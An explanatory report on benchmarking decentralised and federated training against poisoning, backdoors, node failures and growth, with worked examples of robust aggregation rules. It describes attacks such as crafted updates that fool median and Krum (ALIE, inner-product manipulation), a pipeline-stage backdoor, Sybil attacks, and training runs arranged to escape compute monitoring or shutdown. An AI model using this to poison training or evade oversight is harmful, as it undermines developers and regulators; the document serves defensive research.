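# Measuring how well decentralised training withstands poisoning, node failure and growth

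## What is decentralised training, and how can it fail?

Decentralised training builds one AI model on computers that are far apart, often belong to different people, and exchange data over ordinary internet links. Developers normally train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in a data centre where thousands of chips sit close together, connected by very fast cables. A decentralised run uses a set of *peers* instead. A peer, also called a node, may be one graphics card in someone's home or a whole cluster acting as a single unit. Any peer could be dishonest or slow, or could go offline, so a method's usefulness depends on how much sabotage and breakage it can withstand and on how adding peers affects learning.

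The term "decentralised training" covers two situations. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the machines and no central entity coordinates them. Usage elsewhere is looser. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses "decentralised" for both in its survey *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The two situations use largely the same algorithms but differ in trust, since a company linking its own sites has much less reason to fear sabotage than a network that admits strangers.

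### One training step, shared two ways

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In one training step, a computer takes a batch of text, runs it through the model's layers in order, and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases. An optimiser, the rule for changing parameters, then moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest case this is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size.

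Peers can share this work by data parallelism, in which every peer holds the whole model and processes its own batch. The peers then average their gradients, usually by *all-reduce*, an operation that combines values from every peer and gives every peer the result. Because they all apply the same average, their copies of the model stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each peer instead holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. It receives activations (the values one layer passes to the next), runs its layers, and sends the output to the next stage. In the backward pass, gradients of the loss with respect to those activations travel through the stages in reverse.

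Memory is the main reason to choose a pipeline. A home graphics card cannot hold a model with many billions of parameters, but it can hold a few of the model's layers. A pipeline stops if any stage is missing, so frameworks such as SWARM assign several peers to each stage and route data to whichever peer is free.

The choice also affects what a defender can do about a bad peer. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method from the company Pluralis Research for defending pipelines, explains the difference. Under data parallelism, all peers estimate the same gradient, so whoever combines the estimates can limit the influence of outliers. In a pipeline, successive stages produce different activations that can't be averaged, so a defender has to inspect each message as it passes.

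### Why peers cannot average at every step

Data centres routinely average gradients after every step, but home internet is far too slow for this with large models. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters and took roughly 235,000 updates to train. At 32 bits per number, one full exchange of gradients over a typical 60-megabit-per-second upload link would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years. Finishing each exchange within ten minutes on such a link would limit peers to a model of about 600 million parameters.

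The standard answer is to communicate less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind paper whose title abbreviates "distributed low-communication", let each peer train alone for many steps before it sends anything. All peers start a round from the same parameters. Each takes $H$ steps on its own share of the data, then sends the difference between the parameters it started with and those it ended with. This difference is the *pseudo-gradient* (the paper's own term is "outer gradient"), and it plays the part that a gradient plays in an ordinary step. The peers average their pseudo-gradients, and a second, outer optimiser applies the average to the shared model:

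$$\theta^{(t)} = \mathrm{OuterOpt}\Big(\theta^{(t-H)},\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\theta^{(t-H)}-\theta_i^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $\theta^{(t-H)}$ is the shared model at the start of the round, $\theta_i^{(t)}$ is peer $i$'s copy after its local steps, and $n$ is the number of peers. The difference is old minus new because an optimiser subtracts what it receives. If the outer optimiser only subtracts the average, without scaling it, the new shared model is the mean of the peers' models, which is an earlier technique called federated averaging. Douillard and colleagues got better results from Nesterov momentum, which carries part of earlier rounds' updates into the current one.

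In the main experiment, eight peers trained a model of 150 million parameters on web text and communicated once every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a run that used the same amount of computing but averaged gradients at every step. Lengthening the interval between communications from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters, and most runs began from a model that had already been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps.

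Exchanging data less often does not solve the bandwidth problem on its own, since cutting 5,000 years by a factor of 500 still leaves ten. Larger runs also compress what they send, by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest entries, at some loss of quality, which for DiLoCo increases with the number of peers. Pipelines need a different remedy because they must send activations at every step. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has shrunk these activations up to a hundredfold.

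Local steps also make cheating harder to detect. Anyone checking a DiLoCo peer sees only one pseudo-gradient per round, not the several hundred steps that should have produced it. The sure way to check whether the peer ran those steps is to rerun them.

### Who combines the updates

In federated learning, a central server sends a model to many devices. Each device trains the model on data that never leaves the device, and the server averages the updates they send back. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) describes privacy as the field's main motive. The server is a natural place for a defence because every update passes through it, but it is also a single point of failure.

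Gossip learning works without a central server. Each peer swaps updates with a few neighbours and averages them, and repeated swaps spread the information across the network. No single machine can bring the run down, but each peer sees only some of the updates, so it has to judge its neighbours on partial evidence. Long notes that most of this work assumes that the participants are trustworthy, that the pattern of connections is fixed and that the model fits on every peer.

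Internet-scale training of language models borrows from both. Computing power is usually scarcer than data, and the model may be too large for any one participant. Some runs average updates by all-reduce among peers, while others send them through a coordinating machine. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centre that can remain in such a network: a server through which the model synchronises, and an organisation that assigns work and monitors the machines. According to them, no training protocol was fully decentralised in mid-2025. Long listed five properties that open training would need: low communication, models split across peers, freedom to join and leave, tolerance of malicious peers, and tolerance of mixed hardware. At the end of 2024, existing systems had shown many of these separately, but none had shown all five together.

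### How peers fail

The simplest fault is a crash, in which a machine loses power or its network connection and stops. Crashes become more frequent as a system grows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, models the average time between failures anywhere in a system as the average time between failures of one chip, divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes. In lock-step training, where every peer waits for all the others at every step, any of those failures can halt the whole run.

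A slow peer, or straggler, does correct work late. Suppose seven peers finish their local steps in 40 minutes while an eighth, on an older GPU, needs 80. If the round waits for everyone, seven machines sit idle half the time. The original DiLoCo reduces traffic between peers, but they still have to wait for the slowest one.

Silent errors are harder to deal with than crashes. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) contrasts a crash, which is easy to notice, with a silent error, where the hardware returns a wrong number without raising an alarm and training continues from it. A typical case is a flipped bit. Many training runs store numbers in a 16-bit format in which some of the bits, the exponent, set the magnitude, and flipping one exponent bit from zero to one can multiply a gradient by 256 or far more. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent errors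 could affect training at its scale every one to two weeks. They also deliberately flipped bits in two small language models. The most lasting damage came from flips in the part of the model that decides which earlier words to attend to. Those flips barely changed the loss when they happened, so watching the loss is a poor way to catch them.

A Byzantine peer is one that may send anything to other peers. The name comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. The definition covers both faulty hardware and deliberate attacks, so a defence that works against all Byzantine peers doesn't need to distinguish them. A Byzantine peer might, for example, multiply its gradient by minus ten before sending it. Dolatabadi and colleagues also list subtler behaviour, such as resending values from earlier steps or adding noise small enough to stay within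 normal variation. In a pipeline, later stages compute on the corrupted activations, so their output also starts to look abnormal, and a careless detector wrongly flags honest peers.

The last fault is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many peers. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains that this works because averaging rules weight participants by their number, or by how much data they say they have. If one attacker joins ten honest peers and all accounts are weighted equally, the attacker supplies an eleventh of the average, about 9%, with one account and half with ten. A guarantee such as "safe while fewer than a third of peers are malicious" therefore offers little protection where anyone can freely create new identities.

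### Ruining a model and steering it

Some attackers want to ruin the model, so they send updates that raise the loss or keep it from falling. The operators are likely to notice, because they watch the loss. Other attackers want to plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that the finished model shows only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. These attackers want training to go well, and they do not need to hold the whole model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studies an attacker that holds only one middle stage of a pipeline. Networks that pay participants also have free-riders, who submit trivial work to collect the reward and are not trying to affect the model.

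The distinction between sabotage and backdoors matters when reading test results. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried more than 75 attack set-ups against their detector and found that it caught the attacks that raised the loss most but sometimes missed the weak ones. That is a good result against sabotage, because the attacks it misses do little harm. But the detector could still miss a well-made backdoor, which hardly changes the loss and so counts as a weak attack by this measure. The paper states that its scope is disruption of training.

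### Who needs the measurements

The people who run open networks need these measurements most directly. Long points out that once a network rewards computation, participants have a reason to fake it, and an operator has to know how much faking and how many departures a training run can withstand before opening the network to participants.

Large firms decentralise training for a different reason, which is that they need more electricity than a single site can easily supply. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Firms could avoid this problem by spreading training across several smaller data centres in different grid regions. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the chip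 analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites. These firms worry far more about crashes, slow machines and silent errors than about sabotage.

Decentralised training matters to governments because many proposals for overseeing AI assume that training the most capable models takes large clusters that an inspector can find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* is motivated by the concern that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. Kryś and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which a developer splits a run among several cloud providers so that each piece stays below the reporting threshold.

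Researchers disagree about how pressing this is. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that the fears were overstated because only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough of it, wherever those data centres are. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional runs. It found that the computation used by internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, but still thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. The answer depends partly on how well a run that relies on unreliable strangers keeps working as it grows, which can be measured.

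Robustness also makes a dangerous training run harder to stop. An operator can switch off a data centre, but a model spread over many independent peers keeps running as long as enough of them stay online, and peers who earn money from it have a reason to stay. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". An authority that wanted to stop the run could repeatedly join it and send bad gradients, acting as a Byzantine peer, but better detection of saboteurs makes this harder. If verification took little compute and became nearly perfect, Long sees few options left except physical measures such as cutting communications.

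Long argues that open, jointly governed training would still lower the overall risk from advanced AI, but has an interest in that conclusion because Long's employer, Pluralis, depends on such networks for its business. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) shows the same tension in a specific design. It proposes scrambling the boundaries between pipeline stages so that one party posing as many peers cannot collect the model piece by piece, and it acknowledges that this also prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights.

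Current defences are still some way from making a training run unstoppable. SENTINEL relies on honest peers at the first and last layers, and on trusted verifiers that the network's coordinator controls between the stages. Whoever runs those machines can end the training, so an authority with power over the coordinator can end it too. That would change if volunteers took over the verifying, which Dolatabadi and colleagues leave to future work.

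## What should a robustness benchmark measure?

A claim such as "tolerates 25% malicious peers" is hard to use on its own. The malicious peers may have sent random numbers or known exactly how the defence worked. "Tolerates" may mean that the model was as good as one from an undisturbed run, or only that training did not collapse. To make the claim checkable, a tester has to state the threat model, the reference run, the fault that was deliberately varied, the number of repeated runs and the outcome measure.

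Most published work on these choices comes from federated learning, and from small image classifiers rather than language models. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and found that many used tests that were too easy. About 30% tested only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits so simple that models trained on it withstand many attacks with no defence. Around half gave every peer the same mix of data, which makes a bad update easier to spot. About 40% relied on crude attacks such as swapping the labels on training examples.

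### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attackers want, what they know and what they can do. A defence that stops sabotage can still miss a backdoor. According to *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, researchers often test sabotage defences only against sabotage and backdoor defences only against backdoors.

The attacker's knowledge matters because a careful attacker shapes its update to resemble honest ones. Khan and colleagues let their attacker know the aggregation rule and, by default, see every honest update. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, call that access unrealistic because an attacker that waits for the honest updates may miss the deadline for sending its own.

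They also object that many attack papers assume a fixed number of attackers takes part every round. Federated learning on phones typically picks a few devices at random each round, say 10 out of 100. By their calculation, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 devices to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of them picked. Chen and colleagues recommend testing with 1% to 10% malicious devices, picked at random like the others.

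That advice suits phones, which an attacker has to break into one by one, but it suits open training networks poorly. One party can register many peers there, every peer may take part in every round, and peers that average directly with each other see at least part of what the others send. The stronger attacker that Chen and colleagues call idealised may therefore be the realistic one for a permissionless run.

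A headline figure for the share of malicious workers can hide how many of them attack together. In the main SENTINEL experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues made a quarter of the workers at each pipeline stage malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at the same time, so about 6% of workers were misbehaving at any moment. Detection held up when they raised the share of attackers acting together to about 60%, but beyond that the detector began to flag many more honest workers. They also gave the detector 1,000 steps with only honest workers before any attack began, which someone would have to arrange in a network open to strangers from the first step.

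Some attacks are possible only without a central server. For example, a peer that sends updates directly to its neighbours can send each of them a different one, which is called equivocation. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026) tests for it in networks of 4 to 13 nodes.

Finally, the attacker should know about the defence. Khan and colleagues advise testers to build an *adaptive attack*, one tailored to the method under test. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for such tests, automates a simple version by trying many strengths of a standard attack and keeping the one that moves the combined update furthest from the honest average. Dolatabadi and colleagues built an attacker that kept the same kind of running average as their verifier and drifted slowly away from it. Without verification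 the attack ruined training, and with verification the detector caught every attacker. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the defence also designed this single attack, and an outsider with time and a motive might do better.

### References, controls and repeats

The reference run uses ordinary training on a dedicated cluster with the same model, data and settings. Comparing it with an undisturbed decentralised run shows how much decentralising degrades training, and comparing the undisturbed run with an attacked one shows how much harm the attack does. Papers on defences usually report only the second comparison.

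Another control that is easy to add but often missing is an attacked run with no defence, which shows whether the attack does any harm. Khan and colleagues ran a strong attack on a language task with hundreds of thousands of users and few attackers. It had no effect even on plain averaging, so any defence would have appeared to work perfectly. Dolatabadi and colleagues do report this control, and the harm varied widely between attacks. Sending zeros in place of activations raised the undefended model's loss from 3.82 to 11.76, while flipping 1% of the signs in the backward pass raised it only to 3.98.

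The other control is a defended run with no attackers, since a defence can reduce model quality even without an attack. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) included one. In that run, a rival method that limits the size of changes in peers' updates had the lowest final accuracy of the methods compared, because the limit also distorted honest updates.

The tester then varies the fault over several levels. Timing can matter as much as frequency. *Go With The Flow* (2025), which proposes a method for training through churn, notes that the SWARM framework can reroute work if a peer crashes during the forward pass, but must recompute the whole pass if the crash happens during the backward pass. A test that crashed peers only during forward passes would therefore overstate SWARM's robustness.

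Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds, which change the model's starting values and the choice of attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues were able to run five seeds for only two of their attacks, one of which gave a final loss of 3.843 ± 0.008. This spread helps in judging their single runs. The defended model attacked with zeros finished at 3.809, slightly better than the unattacked model's 3.821. The attack surely did not improve training, and a difference of about 0.01 between two single runs is not evidence of an effect.

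### Measuring damage to the model

The basic measure is the *loss gap*,

$$\Delta = L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{ref}},$$

where both runs have processed the same amount of data and the tester measures the loss on unseen text. With accuracy, where higher is better, the subtraction goes the other way.

One gap per attack leaves the reader with a long table, and a defence may stop some attacks and fail against others. González and colleagues reduce the table to a *worst-case* figure. For each attack $a$ in a set $\mathcal{A}$ they take the best accuracy the model reached at any round $t$, then report the lowest of these:

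$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \max_{t} \; \mathrm{acc}_t^{(a)}$$

This stops a designer from reporting only the attacks the defence was built for. It can still overstate robustness in two ways. The worst attack may not be in the set, and a model that reached 80% accuracy and then collapsed to 10% would score 80%. Averaging accuracy over the last rounds instead of taking the best round would fix the second problem.

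For backdoors the usual measure is the *backdoor success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Chen and colleagues argue against reading it off the final round, because the backdoor competes with the model's main task and the rate can swing widely. They average it over the last tenth of the rounds, a set $W$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} \mathrm{ASR}_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W}(\mathrm{ASR}_t - \mu)^2}$$

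Here $\mathrm{ASR}_t$ is the success rate at round $t$, and $\sigma$ measures how unstable it is. They also report accuracy on ordinary inputs. On a dataset of shopping records, one attack's success rate at a particular attacker fraction was high enough to rank it among the most dangerous, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same fraction, so any operator would have noticed.

The *empirical breakdown point* is the smallest attacker fraction at which the loss gap exceeds a tolerance set beforehand by the tester. It differs from the theoretical breakdown point, which covers every possible attack. In *UnlinkableDFL*, Feng, Grübl and colleagues (2026) ran 20 peers with zero to ten attackers and an aggregation rule whose guarantee ends at eight. Accuracy often stayed near that of an unattacked run beyond eight, and the clear failure came with ten label-flipping peers. The guarantee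 ends at eight because a cleverer attack than the two fairly simple ones tested may exist, so these results don't show that the rule is safe with nine.

### Measuring detection

Some defences try to identify attackers and exclude them. Let $TP$ be the number of attackers flagged, $FN$ the attackers missed, $FP$ the honest peers flagged and $TN$ the honest peers left alone. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \quad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

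Precision is the share of flagged peers that were attackers, and recall is the share of attackers that the detector caught. F1 combines them. Many papers report these but not the *false-positive rate*, the share of honest peers wrongly flagged, which matters most to someone deciding whether to contribute a machine.

One result from Dolatabadi and colleagues shows how much this omission can hide. They trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters with three malicious workers for every five honest ones at each attacked stage, and the attackers re-sent activations from 100 steps earlier. The detector had a recall of 100%, a precision of 37.5% and an F1 of 54.5%. But attackers made up 37.5% of the workers in those stages, so flagging every worker there would have given the same scores. The final loss was close to that of an unattacked run, so a reader who looked only at the loss would have found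 nothing wrong. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the false positives in this test need work.

F1 also depends on the fraction of attackers. With 5% attackers, flagging everybody would score about 9.5% instead of 54.5%, so F1 scores from tests with different fractions are not comparable. Detection speed is also worth reporting, since SENTINEL banned most activation attackers within about seven steps but needed more than 200 for some subtle attacks on the backward pass.

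### Measuring lost time

*Goodput* is the share of allocated computing time that peers spend on steps that end up in the final model. It excludes time spent detecting a crash, restarting, reloading a saved copy and repeating lost steps. *Uptime* is the share of time that a peer or a run is online and able to work. It can be much higher than goodput because a run that is repeating lost steps is still online.

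Definitions of goodput differ in the denominator. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides time on retained steps by total elapsed time, which works when all the chips run in lock step. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), on Google's data centres, measures capacity in chip-time, the number of chips multiplied by hours, and splits goodput into three parts: whether a job has the chips it needs, how well the surrounding software keeps it running, and how efficiently the program uses the chips. Chip-time suits decentralised runs better, because goodput by elapsed time is 100% even when half the peers are offline, as long as the rest train without interruption.

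The *participation rate* is the number of peers that complete an averaging round divided by the number expected. An average over the whole network can hide local damage. When one of 32 peers left a sparse network run by Feng and colleagues, distant peers were unaffected and those two hops away recovered, but its direct neighbours kept receiving an incomplete set of updates.

*Time to a given loss* is how long a run takes to reach a target loss $L^*$, so it reflects both learning and delay. *Compute to a given loss* counts chip-hours or arithmetic operations instead of elapsed time, and the two can change by different amounts. When Feng and colleagues added a layer of relays to hide who was sending what, processor time per round roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 14.2 seconds, but elapsed time rose from 6.3 to 40.5 seconds because messages spent much of the round waiting. Comparing runs on different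 hardware also requires ratios such as tokens trained per unit of computing.

### Two invented systems

Suppose two systems train the same model. System A waits for every peer in each round and then filters the updates strictly. System B averages whatever has arrived by a deadline and filters lightly. Each peer fails once per 100 hours of training on average. A failure costs A a quarter of an hour and B one minute. If $W$ is the hours of useful training needed to reach the target loss, $n$ the number of peers and $c$ the hours lost per failure, the total time is

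$$T = W\left(1 + \frac{c\,n}{100}\right).$$

Suppose $W$ is 100 hours for both systems with 64 peers and no attackers. When 20% of peers attack, A still needs 100 hours, but B needs 150 because its weaker filter lets more of the poisoning through. At 30%, A needs 120 hours and B never reaches the target. Suppose also, optimistically, that quadrupling the number of peers cuts $W$ to a quarter.

| Attacker fraction | A, 64 peers | B, 64 peers | A, 256 peers | B, 256 peers |
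|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 116 h | 101 h | 41 h | 26 h |
| 20% | 116 h | 152 h | 41 h | 39 h |
| 30% | 139 h | never | 49 h | never |

A benchmark that reported the loss after a fixed number of steps with 20% attackers would rank A first at any size, because it would not measure elapsed time. A benchmark that tested only peer crashes would rank B first. Both rankings would be correct, but neither would help an operator choose.

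It would help to plot time to the target against attacker fraction, failure rate and peer count. As the attacker fraction rises, B takes longer, and somewhere between 20% and 30% it stops reaching the target. As the failure rate rises, A's time grows much faster than B's. With 64 peers, 20% attackers and a failure per peer every 20 hours, A takes 180 hours and B takes 158. With 20% attackers, B becomes faster than A above about 220 peers, because more peers mean more failures and A loses more time to each one. An average of the table's cells would hide that B is the better choice for a large network of mostly honest volunteers but useless for a network where a third might be hostile.

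### Simulation, emulation and live runs

In a simulation, one program plays all the peers. The tester controls everything, including which peers attack, how the data is split and which random seed the run uses, and can repeat a run exactly. Simulation also needs few resources. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, ran about 1,500 trials of six aggregation rules against six attacks. Simulations are good for measuring loss gaps and breakdown points. They have no real network, so any delays and disconnections depend on the tester's assumptions. Chen and colleagues, for example, draw each device's speed and connection quality from a bell curve, whereas real outages tend to come in clusters, as when one provider's failure disconnects many peers.

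An emulation runs the real networking software, with a separate process for each peer, over an artificial network. Feng and colleagues ran up to 100 peers on a single server, which let them observe waiting time that a count of computing steps would have missed. The tester can still choose the faults and repeat the test. But with 100 peers sharing 50 processor cores, some of the measured delay may come from peers competing for the server's resources. A server fault would also affect every peer at once.

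A live run uses real participants on the real internet, with mixed hardware and unplanned departures. It is the only full test of whether a system copes with those conditions, but it measures resistance to attack poorly. The tester cannot repeat it, and cannot calculate recall because nobody knows how many attackers went undetected. A run may finish well because the system withstood sabotage or because nobody attacked it.

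Testers can avoid part of this problem by planting their own attackers among distributed machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues took a step towards this by training with SENTINEL on 128 geographically distributed instances. Their test included real distance between machines, but not the behaviour of strangers with money at stake.

### Testing faults together

The early survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) covered attacks and ordinary failures in separate parts of one chapter but raised the question of how they relate. Most experiments since then have studied the two separately. Feng and colleagues tested both churn and attackers, but in different experiments, on networks of different sizes and shapes. Li and colleagues had every peer take part in every round because robust aggregation rules assume that attackers send only a minority of the updates received, and a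 random subset of peers might break that assumption.

Otsuka and colleagues tested this case. They trained an image classifier with 25 peers, five of them attackers, and gave each peer a 10% chance of taking part in each round. Attackers made up only a fifth of the network, but a round had two or three participants on average, and a short calculation shows that attackers outnumber honest peers in about 7% of rounds. The chance of this happening at least once in 30 rounds is about 90%. Standard methods with a robust aggregation rule collapsed within the first pass through the data. As a remedy, they proposed that the server keep the last update from each absent peer and include it, so that the rule always covers the whole network. Across three seeds and five attacks, this did best in most settings, but it did badly with some aggregation rules when few peers took part. The breakdown point in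 these experiments depended on both the participation rate and the attacker fraction, and a test that varied only one of them would have missed this.

A slow honest peer can look like an attacker. Suppose one peer needs twice as long as the others for its local steps. If it sends what it has when they finish, its pseudo-gradient reflects half as much training as theirs. If it sends the full result late, the update is based on a model that the others have already replaced, much like the delay attack that SENTINEL is designed to detect. A rule that discards outliers may then drop the same honest peer in every round, so the model would not learn from that peer's data.

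Discarding unusual updates may also let attackers through when some peers are slow. For example, if a rule discards the four most unusual of 20 updates, and those from three slow peers look stranger than those from three careful attackers, the rule removes only one attacker's update and leaves two in the average. *DisAgg* (2026), a protocol that adds up updates without revealing any single one, faces a similar trade-off because it tolerates only a limited share of missing peers. In its test, 10% of the phones have slow connections. The server must either wait for them or raise the share of dropouts it allows to 20% and continue with fewer contributors, which may reduce accuracy.

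Chen and colleagues come closest to a joint test of attackers and unequal machines. They combined uneven data, slow devices and poor connections with random selection of peers. Several backdoor attacks that had looked almost universally strong under ideal conditions became erratic or failed, although some still worked well on images and text. But they deliberately used plain averaging with no defence, so the experiment could not show whether a defence would have expelled slow honest devices. SENTINEL has a safeguard that might help: it bans a worker for mild deviations only after five violations, and cancels a violation after 100 clean steps. A test of this safeguard would run slow honest workers and attackers together, raise the share of each in turn, and report the false-positive rate separately for slow and prompt honest workers.

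## How many poisoned updates can a central aggregator tolerate?

An aggregator that averages the updates it receives can't tolerate any poisoned ones, because a single malicious peer can set the average to any value it likes. Suppose five honest peers send values for some parameter that add up to 5.2, and a sixth peer wants the average to be −3. It sends −23.2, since (5.2 − 23.2)/6 = −3. To do this exactly, the attacker has to see the other updates before sending its own. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, use this attack in their experiments and note that estimates from earlier rounds work almost as well.

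A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation that limits how far outliers can move the result. In theory, several of these rules work as long as fewer than half of the peers are malicious. In tests, many fail at well below that fraction, and some do worse than plain averaging.

### The main rules, worked on one parameter

Suppose five honest peers send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 for a single parameter, which average 1.04. If two attackers each send −10, the plain average of all seven updates is −14.8/7, or about −2.1, so the model would move in the wrong direction.

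The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the values for each parameter and takes the middle one, here 1.0. The *trimmed mean* cuts a fixed number of the sorted values from each end and averages the rest. Cutting two from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average about 0.97. The aggregator has to cut at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, so it needs a good estimate of how many there are.

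*Krum*, which dates from 2017, compares whole updates instead of treating each parameter separately. With $n$ peers, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $g_i$. It then uses the single update with the lowest score. In the example each update has three neighbours. A peer that sent 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the lowest score. An attacker is at distance zero from its partner but far from everyone else, and scores about 240. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, which wastes less of the honest peers' work.

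*Centred clipping* (2021) discards nothing. It starts from the previous round's result $v$ and limits how far any update $x_i$ can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

If $v$ is 1.0 and the radius $\tau$ is 0.5, the honest values count in full, but each attacker's pull shrinks from −11 to −0.5, and the result is 0.89. In one pass, $f$ attackers can add at most $f\tau/n$ to the error, however extreme their values.

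*Nearest-neighbour mixing* prepares the updates for one of the other rules by replacing each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. Each honest value becomes the average of all five honest values, 1.04, while each attacker's becomes (−10 − 10 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/5 = −3.42. The median is then 1.04, the same as the honest average. González and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation because honest peers with different data can send very different updates, and a robust rule may discard them as outliers.

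### Why small biases can do more harm than large ones

An attacker that sends −10 is easy to deal with. But if both attackers copy the lowest honest value, 0.9, three updates are identical. Each has a Krum score of 0.01, the lowest of any update, so Krum chooses 0.9.

| Rule | Attackers send −10 | Attackers send 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.11 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
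| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Centred clipping | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Mixing, then median | 1.04 | 0.94–0.98, depending on ties |

In the right-hand column, Krum is further from the honest average of 1.04 than the plain average is. This small gap can accumulate because the attackers can push the same way in every round. Suppose honest noise shifts the result by about 0.1 in a random direction each round, and the attackers add 0.05 in a fixed direction. After 400 rounds, the noise adds up to roughly 0.1 × √400 = 2 and the attackers' push to 0.05 × 400 = 20, unless honest gradients have begun to pull the model back.

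The best-known attack of this type is A Little Is Enough, or ALIE, from 2019. The attackers calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each parameter, then all send $\mu - z\sigma$. They choose the largest $z$ for which the share of a bell curve lying below $z$ is less than

$$\frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n-f}.$$

With 50 peers and 10 attackers, this fraction is 24/40, so $z$ is about 0.25. About 16 of the 40 honest peers will then, by chance, send values further out than the attackers' value. Together with the 10 attackers, they send 26 of the 50 values, a majority, so the median equals the attackers' value.

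Rules that measure the distance between whole updates have another weakness, which gets worse in large models. If honest updates differ by independent noise in each of $d$ parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about $2d\sigma^2$. The squared distance from an honest update to an attacker's update at $\mu - z\sigma$ is about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. For any $z$ below one, the attacker's update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum tends to pick it.

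In inner-product manipulation, the attackers try to reverse the combined update by sending the honest average multiplied by a negative number, $-\varepsilon$. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this works against plain averaging once $\varepsilon$ exceeds the number of honest peers divided by the number of attackers, which is 2.5 in the seven-peer example. Against robust rules the attackers can use a small $\varepsilon$ because, as *SoK* explains, most of these rules guarantee only that their output stays within a certain distance of the true average. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the guarantee is "within 0.2", an output of −0.1 satisfies it and still raises the loss.

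Peers can limit these attacks by using momentum. Each peer sends a running average of its own gradients, $m_t = (1-\beta)g_t + \beta m_{t-1}$, instead of the latest one. If the noise is independent from step to step, its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, which is about 0.23 for the common setting $\beta = 0.9$. Attackers that must stay within the spread of honest updates to avoid detection can then bias their own updates by less than a quarter as much.

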